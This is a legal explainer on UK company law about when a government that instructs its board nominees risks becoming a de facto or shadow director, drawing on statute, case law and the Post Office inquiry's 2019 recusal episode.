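# Shadow and de facto director liability for governments that instruct their board nominees

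## Nominee directors, de facto directors and shadow directors

A government that owns shares in a company, or has lent it money or rescued it, often has the right to choose one or more of the company's directors. A director chosen this way is a nominee director, and the shareholder, lender or state that chose them is the appointor. The arrangement is lawful and common, but difficulties start when the appointor also wants to tell the director how to vote.

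Under UK company law, a court can treat a person as a director even if they never joined the board. This can happen if the person acted as a director without a valid appointment (a de facto director), or if the real directors habitually followed that person's instructions (a shadow director). A minister, an official or the state itself could therefore owe duties to the company and, if the company fails, face a claim for money from its liquidator. Parliament has exempted only some of what ministers do.

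### The company and its board

A company is a separate legal person. It owns its property, owes its debts and can sue its shareholders. But because it is "an artificial entity", as Lord Hope put it in the UK Supreme Court's *Holland v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2010), it can act only through human beings.

For most purposes those human beings are the directors. Under the standard articles of association (a company's internal constitution), they manage the business collectively, as a board, and each director has one vote. Shareholders vote only on the matters that statute or the articles reserve for them, and they can remove a director by a simple majority of votes. A shareholder with 51 per cent has no general right to order the company to close a factory. For that it needs a special resolution, which takes three quarters of the votes, a right written into the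 articles, or different directors.

*First Witness Statement of Richard Graeme Watson* (Watson, 2024) describes how this works when the shareholder is the state. Watson had been general counsel of UK Government Investments (UKGI), the Treasury-owned company that looks after many of the state's shareholdings. He gave the statement to the public inquiry into the Post Office, a state-owned company that had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. On Watson's account, ministers set the Post Office's objectives and the company ran its own operations. The state could influence the company through its funding and its rights under the articles, including powers over the appointment of the chair and the removal of directors, but this influence had limits. In 2018 Tom Cooper, UKGI's nominee on the board, was very keen for the company to consider options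 for settling a lawsuit by the branch managers. Watson raised this with the Post Office's general counsel, who replied that the company could not even think about settlement until after the first trial.

Judges uphold the distinction between a company and the people behind it, even though it can seem technical. Mr Holland, the defendant in the Supreme Court case, had set up 42 companies with his wife. The sole director of each was another company, of which the Hollands were directors. Mr Holland took the decisions. The 42 companies paid unlawful dividends and became insolvent owing about £3.5 million in corporation tax, and the tax authority sued him as their de facto director. It lost by three votes to two. The majority held that Mr Holland's acts were those of a director of the corporate director, because he had acted only in that capacity. Parliament has since required every company to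 have at least one human director, but the court's reasoning still applies, and it matters to any state that holds investments through its own companies.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Sections 171 to 177 of the *Companies Act 2006* set out seven general duties. A director must act within the powers the constitution gives, promote the success of the company, exercise independent judgment, use reasonable care, skill and diligence, avoid conflicts of interest, refuse benefits from third parties, and declare any interest in the company's proposed transactions.

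Directors, including nominees, owe these duties to the company, not to the shareholder who picked them. Cooper worked for UKGI, but as a director he owed his duties to the Post Office. The claim for a breach therefore also belongs to the company. Moore's *Obligations in the Shade* lists those who can start it: the board, a majority of the shareholders, or a minority using a special procedure called a derivative claim. A state that owns every share is unlikely to start proceedings against itself. A claim becomes more likely when the company is insolvent and a liquidator, who answers to the creditors, takes over its claims.

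### Three kinds of director

The Act does not fully define "director". Section 250 provides only that the word includes "any person occupying the position of director, by whatever name called". Judges and Parliament have between them developed three categories.

A *de jure* director is one with a valid appointment. Cooper is the example from government.

A *de facto* director is someone who acts as a director without having been validly appointed. Lord Collins explained in *Holland* that for almost 150 years the term covered people who continued to act as directors although their appointment was defective or had expired. Judges extended it to people who had never been appointed only in the late 1980s. The usual starting point is *Re Hydrodam* (1994), where Mr Justice Millett asked whether the person had taken on functions "which could properly be discharged only by a director". Suppose a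 department lends money to a steelmaker and sends an official to its board meetings as an observer. Listening and reporting back would not make the official a director. But if the official later votes on whether to approve the accounts, and the directors count the vote, a court might well find that the official is a de facto director.

A *shadow* director, under section 251(1), is a person "in accordance with whose directions or instructions" a company's directors are "accustomed to act". The person stays off the board and works through those who are on it. The clearest example from government comes from Malaysia, whose statute has a similar test but refers expressly to a majority of the directors. Shanmugam and Siew (2021), in *Shadow Director*, report that the Malaysian High Court found a former prime minister to have been a shadow director of a company in which he "had enormous influence".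 A more typical case would be a minister's office that writes to a board before every meeting with the decisions it wants, and gets them.

The definition of a shadow director refers to "the directors", in the plural. Witney (2016), in *Duties owed by shadow directors*, notes that judges have read this to mean all of them or at least a governing majority, so a state that controls one nominee on a board of nine falls well short of being a shadow director. Despite the name, the test does not require secrecy. Millett described a shadow director as someone who "lurks in the shadows", but Moore points out that the Court of Appeal later held that lurking is common but not required. A government that instructs a board by open letter can therefore still be a shadow director.

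Millett also thought that the two categories almost never overlap. Later judges have been less strict, but the label still matters. For instance, the summary procedure that the tax authority used against Mr Holland applies to de facto directors but not to shadow directors.

### The wartime origin of the shadow director

The definition dates from the First World War and was meant to expose foreign, especially German, control of British companies. In February 1917, Major Hunt asked the Board of Trade for a law to publish the names of all company directors and managers (Hansard, 1917). A 1916 Act had made firms register such details but had left out limited companies, whose directors "may be Germans or naturalised Germans".

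A Bill was before the Commons by June 1917. A company's real controllers could have kept their names off a bare register of directors by appointing dummies, so clause 3 widened "director" to include anyone whose directions or instructions the directors were accustomed to follow. The text printed in Hansard on 22 June is almost the same as today's section 251(1). It became section 3 of the Companies (Particulars as to Directors) Act 1917, which Moore and Witney both identify as the source of the modern definition.

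Nominees came up as early as second reading, when, according to Hansard, Sir J. Rutherford asked about a company whose British directors were "merely the nominees of a debenture holder" (a lender), who might be an alien. The Solicitor-General, Sir Gordon Hewart, answered that the clause did not apply to a debenture holder as such, but did apply to one whose instructions the directors were accustomed to follow. An adviser could give a government much the same answer now. The right to choose directors does not make the state a shadow director, but it may become one if it instructs them and they habitually obey.

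In 1917 the only consequence of meeting the test was an entry on a form. The form, published that August in The Edinburgh Gazette's *The Companies (Particulars as to Directors) Act, 1917* (1917), asked for each director's nationality and, if different, "nationality of origin". Heavier consequences came later, in stages. Moore traces an extension to fraudulent trading to 1928 and the name "shadow director" to the Companies Act 1980. Liability for wrongful trading, which means continuing to trade when a director ought to have seen that insolvency was unavoidable, followed in 1986. The wording of the test hardly changed during this time. Parliament had designed it for enemy shareholders, but its ordinary meaning had come to cover the British government as well, and section 251 contained no exemption for ministers until May 2015.

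### Who "the government" is

A court cannot act on a statement as vague as "the government told the board to do it". It will want to know who gave the instruction and on whose behalf, and there are at least five candidates.

The first is a **Secretary of State**. Most are corporations sole, which means the office is itself a legal person and keeps its shares and contracts when the minister changes. The government incorporated several new offices this way when it reorganised its departments in 2023, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023) explains. One was the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose department leads on AI.

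Watson, a government lawyer, told an inquiry that a **department** has no separate legal existence. It is the administrative office of the Secretary of State, and junior ministers use the Secretary of State's powers by delegation. This explanation has no authority as precedent, but it is the orthodox view.

No Secretary of State heads the Treasury, but section 8 of the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975 includes it in the term "Minister of the Crown". The Companies Act uses that definition for its ministerial exemption, so the Treasury can rely on the exemption.

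An official normally acts in the minister's name under the *Carltona* principle, but there are exceptions. FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) discusses *R v Adams*, in which the government relied on *Carltona* to defend a detention order that no Secretary of State had personally considered. The Supreme Court held that the statute required the minister to decide personally. A civil servant's email to a nominee will therefore usually count as the minister's, but anyone who relies on a particular statutory power should check who may use it.

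The last case is a **company that the state owns**, such as UKGI or the British Business Bank. It is a separate legal person from its shareholder and is not a minister. Its staff do not speak for a minister merely because the state holds the shares.

The authorities do not fully agree on whether the legal entity behind a minister's actions is the minister or the Crown. Watson told the inquiry that the Secretary of State is "the only legal entity". But in a dispute over who was the tenant of office buildings that ministers had leased in the 1970s, the House of Lords decided, as Estates Gazette reported, that it was the Crown, in the sense of the government as a whole. Simcock's *One and Many* also traces from the Middle Ages a doctrine that all Secretaries of State hold the same office under different titles. The point could matter a good deal in a shadow director case. If the Treasury, the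 business department and the science department each send a board an occasional instruction, no one of them may have done enough to make the directors "accustomed" to obey, but their instructions might be enough if treated together as acts of a single Crown. The departments' separate incorporation is an argument against combining them, but a prudent adviser would assume that a liquidator will try to do so.

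The available defences also depend on who gives the instructions. The ministerial exemption covers ministers but not state-owned companies. Section 251(3), by contrast, protects a parent company from owing the general duties as a shadow director merely because its subsidiary's board follows its instructions. This protection applies only to a "body corporate", a term which elsewhere in the Act excludes corporations sole, so UKGI could in principle rely on it as the parent of a subsidiary, but a Secretary of State could not. When a parent company's directors, acting as its board, instruct a subsidiary, the parent becomes the shadow director and its individual directors do not; Millett suggested as much in *Hydrodam*, and Lord Hope adopted the passage in *Holland*. It is a fair inference that a court would reason the same way about civil servants acting for a minister, but those cases were about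 companies.

Two of these actors can easily back the same company. In April 2026 Computer Weekly reported that the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which buys stakes in British AI companies, had invested in the AI developer Ineffable in partnership with the British Business Bank. If the unit and the bank each asked such a company's board to vote the same way, the two requests would need separate legal analysis.

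### The order of questions

An adviser to a government with a nominee on a board would take the questions in roughly this order:

1. What may the nominee lawfully do with the instruction?
2. Who gave it, and do the directors follow that person's instructions often enough to make the giver a shadow director?
3. Has any official gone further and acted as a director in person?
4. If so far the answers are bad, does the ministerial or the statutory-function exemption apply?
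5. Has Parliament passed a special provision for this company or this rescue?
6. What would the state owe as a director, and can anyone sue it?
7. Is the company incorporated somewhere else, where the answers differ?

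## What a nominee may do with an instruction from government

Suppose a government department owns 40 per cent of a shipbuilder and has chosen one of its directors. The night before the board is due to decide whether to close a yard, the minister's office emails the nominee to say that the minister wants a vote against closure. The nominee may tell the other directors what the minister thinks, but may vote as the minister wishes only after deciding independently that keeping the yard open is right for the company.

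### Independent judgment and the success of the company

Two of the general duties determine how a nominee may respond to an instruction from government. The first, in section 173, is to exercise independent judgment. A nominee can take advice, listen to lobbying and arrive with a strong view, but must make their own decision. A nominee who votes against closing a yard only because the minister's office asked them to breaches section 173, even if keeping the yard open was the better choice.

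Under section 172, a director must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. They must also have regard to factors such as the long-term consequences, the interests of employees and the effect on the community. This gives the shipbuilder's nominee considerable discretion. If the government is also the yard's main customer, a minister's anger is a commercial risk that any sensible director would weigh. Courts mostly ask what the director honestly believed and are reluctant to second-guess business decisions. But a nominee who thinks closure is best for the company cannot vote against it to help the minister hold a nearby seat.

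Many state-owned companies exist partly to provide a public service, and section 172(2) allows for this. If a company's purposes include something other than its shareholders' benefit, its directors must to that extent pursue those purposes instead. A government that wants to keep a loss-making service open can therefore write the service into the company's articles at the start, which may spare its nominee an argument later.

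Section 173 has two exceptions. One is for an agreement "duly entered into by the company" that restricts its directors' future discretion. If the shipbuilder takes a rescue loan and promises in return not to close a yard for five years, its directors can keep that promise without breaching section 173. The Court of Appeal took this approach before the Act in *Fulham Football Club v Cabra Estates* (1992). The club's directors had promised to support a developer's plans for its ground in return for large payments to the club. They later changed their minds and argued that their duties to the club released them from the promise, but the court rejected the argument. The company itself must make the agreement, so a private letter in which the nominee promises the minister a vote does not qualify.

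The other exception covers conduct that the company's constitution authorises. The articles might let a nominee take the appointor's interests into account, or let the shareholder direct the whole board. Under section 257, the constitution also includes certain shareholder resolutions. But both exceptions relax only the duty of independent judgment. Even if the articles let a nominee consider the government's interests, the nominee may not vote for something he or she believes will harm the company.

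### How judges have treated nominees

The best-known statement of the rule comes from Lord Denning's dissent in *Boulting v ACTAT* (1963). The film-makers John and Roy Boulting argued that, as managing directors of their own production company, they could not properly belong to a trade union that represented its employees. Lord Denning compared them with nominee directors. He saw nothing wrong in appointing a nominee "so long as the director is left free to exercise his best judgment", but considered terms that bound the director to obey a patron "beyond doubt unlawful". The case did not involve a nominee, so the remark is not binding, but lawyers still rely on it. On Denning's test, an appointment letter that obliges a nominee to vote as the department directs is unlawful even if the department never sends a direction.

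In *Scottish Co-operative Wholesale Society v Meyer* (1959), the nominees were at fault for doing too little. The society had set up a textile company with two outside experts. It held most of the shares and chose three of the five directors, all of whom also sat on its own board. When it no longer needed the company, it moved the trade to its own department and starved the company of supplies, and the nominees did nothing to stop it. The House of Lords held that the society had oppressed the two minority shareholders and ordered it to buy their shares. Lord Denning thought the nominees had been in "an impossible position" once the two businesses' interests diverged, but were wrong to put the society first. He treated their inaction as part of the oppression. A government that tells its nominee to keep quiet could therefore face an oppression claim if the company has a minority shareholder.

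The clearest modern guidance is in *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), a dispute over a Welsh rugby company. Lord Justice Stanley Burnton said that nomination alone does not create a duty to the person who made it, though a nominee may owe the appointor duties for some other reason, such as a contract of employment. The nominee may also take the appointor's interests into account, provided that he or she genuinely considers every decision to be best for the company. A government's nominee can therefore argue the minister's case to the board, as long as he or she believes it.

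In *Central Bank of Ecuador v Conticorp* (2015), a director of a Bahamian investment company approved ruinous exchanges of its assets on the instructions of people connected with a failing Ecuadorian bank. The Privy Council found that he had breached his duty because he had given no independent thought to the company's own interests. It also held the people behind the transactions liable for dishonestly assisting the breach. Dishonesty would be unusual in a government case, but the judgment shows that people who instruct a director can be liable as well as the director. Privy Council decisions do not normally bind English courts but carry great weight with them.

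### What UKGI tells its nominees

UK Government Investments (UKGI) gives its nominees a slide deck, the *Shareholder NED Induction Pack* (2023), which contains a fair summary of the law. (A "shareholder NED" is a non-executive director whom the state, as shareholder, has nominated.) According to the pack, nominees must not "blindly follow instructions" from an appointor, even where voting as instructed would breach no other duty. They cannot agree in advance to vote a certain way regardless of the company's success. They can consider the appointor's interests, particularly if the articles or an agreement with the company authorise it. The pack also includes a disguised version of *Meyer*, with a question about what the three nominees should have done on each of their two boards.

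UKGI warned that a nominee may need to resign or withdraw from a decision if the minister is "very clear" about wanting something contrary to the company's proposed course. Its reason was that a nominee who votes against the minister might frustrate state policy, a concern that comes from the Civil Service Code and not from company law.

UKGI's nominees are usually its own senior staff, and the pack treats them as civil servants. Under the Civil Service Code, which forms part of a civil servant's terms of employment, officials must not frustrate policies by declining to take, or abstaining from, action that follows from ministers' decisions. A nominee can therefore face a choice between voting with the minister, which may breach section 172, and voting against, which may breach the Code.

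In strict law, the nominee's duty to the company comes first. A contract of employment is not one of the exceptions to section 173, and the Code requires civil servants to comply with the law, so a minister cannot use the Code to demand a breach of duty. The nominee still works for the government, however, which is why UKGI recommends withdrawal. But withdrawal is not a perfect answer. The Code mentions abstaining as well as refusing, so a careful nominee would get the department's agreement before leaving the room. Withdrawal also deprives the company of a director's judgment on a question that may matter a great deal to it. A nominee who withdraws is still a director, and UKGI points out in its own pack that a court can examine the reasoning behind action "not taken".

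It is disputable how often the company's and the shareholder's interests conflict. In a guidance note for its staff, UKGI (2023) described the nominee as wearing two "hats" and expected conflicts only in rare circumstances. If a nominee had to withdraw regularly, UKGI would reconsider whether the arrangement was appropriate. Its *Closing Submissions on Behalf of UK Government Investments* to the Post Office inquiry add that the interests of a company and its only shareholder usually coincide. That seems optimistic for a company partly funded by subsidy. As UKGI recognised, such a company wants as much public money as it can get, while the state wants to pay as little as possible for the same result.

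The government has tried to keep a nominee's role on the board separate from their role as an official. When it first put a nominee on the Post Office board in 2012, its officials were negotiating the company's funding. UKGI's *Preliminary Internal Review into the Post Office and the Horizon IT System* records that the nominee, Susannah Storey, therefore stayed outside the negotiating team and did not share her board papers with it. UKGI later combined the roles of nominee and team leader, but it still advises departments not to appoint the official who makes policy for the company as nominee.

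### When the shareholder can authorise the nominee

Where the state owns every share, it has a simpler option. The Secretary of State can in effect permit the nominee to follow an instruction, because shareholders who all agree and know the facts can usually authorise something that would otherwise be a breach of duty. An adviser would want that consent in writing and from the Secretary of State as shareholder. An email from a policy official about what the minister "would like" is not enough. The written consent would also be useful evidence for anyone who later tried to show that the state had been instructing the board. With 40 per cent of the shipbuilder, the department could not give the consent alone.

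The larger limit is insolvency. Shareholders can give up their own interests but not those of creditors, whom directors must consider once a company is in serious financial trouble. UKGI tells nominees that authorisation does not help if insolvency is "a possible outcome", which is a more cautious test than the "probable or imminent" insolvency on its slide about creditors. The caution makes sense because governments tend to give their firmest instructions to companies that are running out of money, when shareholder consent gives a nominee the least protection.

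The state can also direct the board openly, if the company's articles of association allow it. According to UKGI, Article 7F of the Post Office's articles lets the shareholder, as a last resort, direct the board to take a particular action. The nominee then no longer has to choose between the government and the company, because the instruction goes to every director under the company's constitution. UKGI warned that using the power could weaken the board and provoke a bad reaction, and it preferred negotiation.

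### The Post Office board in March 2019

The papers of the Post Office inquiry contain an unusually full record of government lawyers telling a nominee, Tom Cooper, how to handle a decision. Cooper, a former mergers banker, told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that he sat on the Post Office's board from March 2018 to May 2023.

On 15 March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave judgment in the first trial between the Post Office and its branch managers. The Post Office lost heavily, and the judge was scathing about its conduct. A second trial, on the reliability of the Horizon accounting software, had begun before him four days earlier. The Post Office's lawyers proposed asking him to stand down from the case for apparent bias. Lord Neuberger, a former President of the Supreme Court, advised that it had "little option" but to do so.

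That afternoon Cooper told the department's most senior official, Sir Alex Chisholm, that the company wanted a quick decision. *Email from Richard Watson to Tom Cooper* (2019) shows that the government's lawyers had settled on an approach by the evening. Watson, then UKGI's general counsel, was not convinced that Cooper had a conflict of interest, but thought it "presentationally difficult" for a government-appointed director to help decide whether to challenge a judge's impartiality. Patrick Kilgarriff, a legal director at the department, suggested that Cooper should make sure the board understood how serious the step was, and that he could then stand back. His colleague Gareth Evans agreed, adding that it "would be painful if Tom was the casting vote either way".

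Cooper asked for a script, and on 18 March Watson (2019) sent him two versions. In both, Cooper would tell the board that the decision was properly the board's and that he did not think it appropriate to take part, but could still raise questions. In the first, he would also ask the board to consider the effect on the shareholder, including the cost and the difficulty ministers would have explaining in Parliament that this was the company's decision. The second left out this request and gave Cooper an answer in case anyone asked whether the board should worry that people would see the application as a government attack on the judiciary. He would say no, because the Post Office was a separate legal entity and the shareholder was not involved. That answer would have been much less convincing if Cooper had voted.

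The note that came with the first version of the script matters more than the script itself. In it, Watson told Cooper that the Secretary of State "does not have the power to direct you" to stay out, and that Cooper could properly decide to take part. On those terms the script was advice, which section 173 allows a director to take if he makes up his own mind. In his later statement to the inquiry, however, Watson recalled Cooper saying that the department did not want him anywhere near the decision. This sounds more like an instruction, although Watson was remembering a conversation from more than five years before.

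It is also hard to see what the company gained from Cooper's withdrawal, since he withdrew because of how the government would look. Under the *Hawkes* test, he could give weight to that concern only if he honestly thought that withdrawing was consistent with the company's interests. In his favour, UKGI says that he attended the discussions and satisfied himself that the board understood what would follow if the application failed. The chair, Tim Parker, also stayed out of the decision, because he held a role with the Ministry of Justice. The remaining directors decided to apply. The judge refused the application on 9 April, the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal a month later, and the Horizon trial did not resume until June.

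The evidence links the script to the separation of powers, the principle that ministers and judges should keep out of each other's work, and does not support reading it as an attempt to stop the state becoming a shadow director. Watson explained that the question had gone up through the Government Legal Department and that the advice that came back concerned this principle. The department also wanted to avoid making the board's decision depend on the minister's approval. On the morning of 18 March he had given the Post Office's general counsel a similar reason in *Post Office Litigation* (2019): the government did not want people to think it was failing to uphold judicial independence. Neither his statement nor the emails in which the lawyers worked out the script mention shadow directorship. UKGI did deny in its closing submissions that its nominees act as "shadow executives or shadow boards",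 but that passage is about who runs the business, not section 251.

### Whether the government kept too far away

The government has also been criticised more widely for leaving the Post Office to itself for too long. Margot James, the postal minister from 2016 to early 2018, told the inquiry it had been a mistake not to step in over the branch managers' lawsuit, according to AOL's *Government should have intervened at time of Post Office lawsuit, ex-minister says*. The Post Office and UKGI had both argued at the time that the litigation was an operational matter for the company. In its closing submissions, UKGI later accepted that more direct intervention had been possible and that treating the dispute as operational was "inadequate". Richard Callard, Cooper's predecessor, accepted that political pressure may have led him to promote keeping the minister at a distance when good corporate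 governance called for something else.

UKGI defends keeping the department at a distance from the Post Office's decisions, citing Sarah Munby, a witness who warned that too much departmental involvement would "politicise" and "gum-up" decisions that belong to qualified managers. It also blames the Post Office's executives, who did not give the board or the shareholder an accurate account of the risks, and argues that a different kind of shareholder representative would probably not have uncovered the truth. UKGI calls the March 2019 episode exceptional and denies that it exposed a flaw in the nominee system. Ministers could still have made their views known by speaking to the chair or the chief executive, or by attaching conditions to the company's funding.

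UKGI has a reasonable case on the recusal decision. The board had emphatic advice from eminent lawyers, Cooper asked questions before he withdrew, and one more vote might not have changed the outcome. UKGI's defence is weaker for the years before, and company law does not strengthen it, because section 173 stops a nominee from obeying a minister but not from asking for documents, challenging the executives or telling the board that the shareholder is worried. Cooper did a good deal of this after 2018, for instance by pressing the board to replace its lawyers, and some people at the Post Office complained that he was behaving too much like an executive.

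Under internal guidance updated in March 2024, UKGI now tells staff not to let a company's "perceived operational independence" stop them pursuing serious concerns. The formal division of responsibility remains. Under the Department for Business and Trade's *Post Office Limited Shareholder Relationship Framework Document* (2025), the department appoints a senior UKGI employee to the Post Office board, and the board has operational control.

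The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has yet to give his view. He said in July 2026, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that he was still some months from finishing the five remaining volumes of his report, which will cover the history of Horizon and the litigation.

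## When instructing a board makes the state a shadow director

A government that tells its nominees how to vote risks becoming a shadow director, whether or not the nominees breach their own duties. That status depends on how the board behaves over a period, so one email to one nominee will not create it. But a department can become a shadow director through a series of messages that each looked harmless at the time.

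### The elements, strict and relaxed

The classic breakdown of the definition comes from *Re Hydrodam (Corby) Ltd*. The company belonged, through a chain of subsidiaries, to Eagle Trust plc, and its only appointed directors were two Channel Islands companies. Hobson (1998), in *The Law of Shadow Directorships*, describes how the liquidator sued 14 defendants for wrongful trading and two of Eagle Trust's directors asked the court to strike out the claims against them. Mr Justice Millett did so. In a passage that Rose (2013), in *Smithton Ltd v Naggar*, quotes, he said that a claimant must prove:

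1. who the company's directors are, whether de jure or de facto;
2. that the defendant directed them how to act, alone or with others;
3. that they acted as directed; and
4. that they were accustomed to do so.

Millett then added the gloss that there had to be "a pattern of behaviour in which the board did not exercise any discretion" of its own. This requirement would strongly favour a government, because almost any board can produce minutes showing that it discussed the minister's letter before doing what the letter asked.

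The Court of Appeal removed most of that defence in *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), where the Secretary of State sought to disqualify two men, John Deverell and Peter Hopkins, from acting as directors. The trial judge had looked for a board that was subservient or had surrendered its discretion. Lord Justice Morritt held that the statute did not require this. The statute's purpose was to identify people, other than professional advisers, with "real influence in the corporate affairs of the company". A subservient board would be good evidence of such influence, but a claimant could succeed without one, even if the directors considered the instructions before following them.

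Morritt also distrusted the usual description of a board as a puppet or cat's paw. In a passage quoted in *Instant Access Properties Ltd v Rosser & others* (Morgan, 2018), he said it implies more control than the definition requires. His example was an owner living abroad who runs a company through a local board, openly gives it directions from time to time and otherwise takes no part in management. Much the same description fits a state shareholder. A minister's department won this wide reading of the definition, which also applies to ministers unless an exemption protects them.

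### Who gave the instruction

A claimant must identify which minister, department or state-owned company issued the instruction, usually from the sender's job title, the authority the sender acted under and any record of who approved the message.

Millett's second element reduces this obstacle for a claimant, because the defendant need only be "one of the persons" who directed the board. If a department and a private co-investor agree on what they want and both tell the directors, the department cannot defend itself by pointing to the other investor.

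### What counts as a direction or instruction

A court decides for itself whether a message was a direction or instruction. The sender's intention, the recipient's understanding and any label put on the message are relevant but not conclusive. In many cases, Morritt said, it is enough to prove the communication and its consequence. Suppose a private secretary writes that the minister "would be grateful if the board could look again" at a redundancy plan, and the board drops the plan. If the board complies every time it gets such a request, neither the polite wording nor a line at the foot of the email saying that it is not an instruction will help the state much.

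Advice can count as well. Morritt reasoned that direction, instruction and advice all involve guidance, and that Parliament would not have needed to exempt professional advice if advice fell outside the definition. That exemption covers a lawyer who advises a board on the law, but probably not a policy official who advises it to choose a particular supplier. The official would have to rely on the exemptions for government.

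The government must still communicate with the board in some way. If a board guesses what the minister would like and does it unprompted, nobody has directed it. Hobson cites a remark by Millett, made outside court, that nobody becomes a shadow director without consciously meaning to control what the board decides. Under *Deverell*, a claimant need not prove what either side expected, and so may not have to prove that intention separately, but a government that has said nothing is in a strong position. Morgan drew a related distinction between directing a board and reporting to it. An outsider who attends meetings to update the directors is not telling them what to do merely by giving those updates.

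A harder question is whether the instruction must be given to the directors in their capacity as directors. In the New Zealand case *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank*, the defendant alleged to be a shadow director was the New Zealand Dairy Board, a statutory body that owned all of a can-making company and employed all its directors as senior executives. The Dairy Board also decided that the company would make no profit. Mr Justice Thomas nevertheless held that it was not a shadow director, because it had left its executives to run the company in its interests without giving them identifiable instructions as directors. When it did issue a firm instruction, it addressed the company rather than the company's board.

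Hobson rightly calls the distinction between instructing a company and instructing its directors artificial. Someone has to carry out an instruction to a company, and if the directors habitually see that it is done, the sender has the influence that the definition of a shadow director is meant to cover. After *Deverell* an English court would probably agree, so a department should not expect protection from addressing its letters to the company rather than the directors.

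### How much of the board must comply

The rule that at least a governing majority of the directors must comply developed gradually. In *Re Unisoft Group Limited (No 3)* (1994), Mr Justice Harman was sure that controlling one director among several was not enough. An outsider had to control the whole board "or at the very least a governing majority of it". He thought it should be the whole board, but did not rule out a majority. Ten years later, in *Lord v Sinai Securities Ltd and others*, Mr Justice Hart spoke of all the directors or "a consistent majority".

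Mr Justice Lewison gave the fullest reasons for the majority rule in *Ultraframe v Fielding* (2005). He accepted that "the directors" does not naturally mean "most of the directors", but the policy was to make a person who effectively controls a company answerable like a director. If every director had to follow the instructions, a single inactive director could let the controller escape liability. He therefore held that it was enough for a governing majority to comply. Mr Justice David Richards repeated the rule in 2012, in a dispute over the Barclay brothers' role in a company called Coroin. These are all High Court decisions, so the Court of Appeal could still disagree, but nothing in *Deverell* suggests that it would.

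### How often, and from when

Directors are "accustomed" to act on instructions only if they do so, as Harman put it, "over a period of time and as a regular course of conduct", and not just on one occasion. No judge has fixed a minimum number of instructions or months.

An outsider can be a shadow director even if the board makes many decisions on its own, as long as the directors usually follow the outsider's instructions when they receive them. The subject of the instructions matters more than their number. CMS Law-Now's summary of *Deverell* reads the case as requiring influence over matters essential to the company's governance, including its financial decisions. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* describes a later disqualification case in which control over how three companies used their trading income, and which trade creditors they paid, was enough. A government department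 that approves a distressed company's payment list every week may be exercising similar control.

A director can also be accustomed to acting on someone's instructions despite occasionally refusing to. In *Instant Access*, the two appointed directors of a property business were Mrs Gifford, an accountant with no real business experience, and a corporate director called Lumley. Morgan found that two outsiders, Mr Moore and Mr Rosser, expected Mrs Gifford to act on their instructions. He held that she was accustomed to doing so, even though she sometimes did not.

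That case shows the kind of evidence that can support a successful claim. The man who acted for Lumley testified that it took instructions from Rosser and, less often, Moore. The chief operating officer accepted in cross-examination that Rosser was "effectively CEO" and that everyone did what he said. A note on Mrs Gifford's computer recorded that Rosser had the "final say on all agreements/contracts". Morgan treated the note with caution because those left behind at a failing company had reasons to blame Rosser, but many other documents supported it. He held both men to be shadow directors for at least some of the company's activities. He still thought it necessary to ask whether the directors had followed the two men's instructions on the particular decisions being challenged.

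The timing of instructions can matter as much as their frequency. Lewison held in *Ultraframe* that a person becomes a shadow director only once the board has become accustomed to obeying, and that this does not invalidate earlier transactions. Suppose a department starts instructing the shipbuilder's board in January and a court finds that the habit had formed by June. If the board approved a loan in January on the department's first instruction, the department was not yet a shadow director. This gives a government some protection in the first days of a rescue, but it may last only weeks if the board meets and obeys every day.

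### Two nominees on a board of five

The leading decision on an appointor whose nominees are a minority of the board is the Privy Council's *Kuwait Asia Bank EC v National Mutual Life Nominees Ltd* (1990), an appeal from New Zealand. The bank and another shareholder, Kumutoto Holdings, had a beneficial interest in about 80 per cent of AIC Securities, a deposit-taking company. Under their agreement, Kumutoto chose three of AIC's five directors and the bank chose two of its employees, Mr House and Mr August.

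AIC Securities collapsed in August 1986. Its depositors claimed $14.5 million from National Mutual, the trustee that was supposed to protect their interests, and National Mutual settled for $6.75 million. It then tried to recover money from others, suing the auditors first, then the directors, and finally seeking to add the bank as a defendant. It argued, among other things, that the bank was a director because House and August were accustomed to act on the bank's directions.

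The Privy Council rejected this. Lord Lowry pointed out that House and August were two of five directors and that Kumutoto had appointed the other three. National Mutual had not alleged that the board as a whole was accustomed to obey the bank, and he thought it inherently unlikely. So the bank was not a director even if its two employees did everything it asked.

The Privy Council also rejected National Mutual's argument that the bank was vicariously liable for its nominees' negligence. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, and sitting on this board was arguably part of House and August's jobs. But a director's duties are personal. When House and August acted as directors, they had to put the bank's wishes aside, and they could not have defended a breach by saying the bank had told them to commit it. They were also not acting as the bank's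 agents. Lord Lowry was concerned about limited liability too, because a shareholder liable to creditors for the conduct of every director it chose would have no limit on its losses. A shareholder has good reason to want competent nominees, but it owes creditors no duty to make sure they are competent.

Lord Lowry said that, without fraud or bad faith, the bank was not liable to National Mutual for any instructions or advice it gave its two nominees. That statement is very helpful to governments, but it needs care because the Privy Council was deciding whether National Mutual's written claim disclosed a case against the bank, and had no evidence of what the bank had actually said to anyone. If National Mutual had alleged that Kumutoto's three directors also took their lead from the bank, the result might have been different. Lawyers have often cited the case as authority that someone is a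 shadow director only if every director obeys them. Hobson thinks it confirms only that control of a minority is insufficient, and *Ultraframe* is consistent with his reading.

### Apple and the failed merger

Governments often influence companies through money, and a company that needs the money may have little real choice about what it does. *Buzzle Operations v Apple Computer Australia* is the best authority on when hard bargaining becomes direction.

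Six Australian retailers of Apple products merged in 2000 to form Buzzle. William Fry's *Shadow Directors* (2012) describes Apple as heavily involved. Apple advised on the merger's structure and Buzzle's financial systems, supplied stock on credit and took a charge over Buzzle's assets as security. Buzzle was insolvent by November 2000 but carried on trading. Apple appointed receivers in March 2001 and liquidators followed in 2002, according to Lavan's *The dangers of lurking in the shadows*. The liquidators sued Apple and its finance director, James Likidis, arguing that both had been shadow directors and were liable for insolvent trading.

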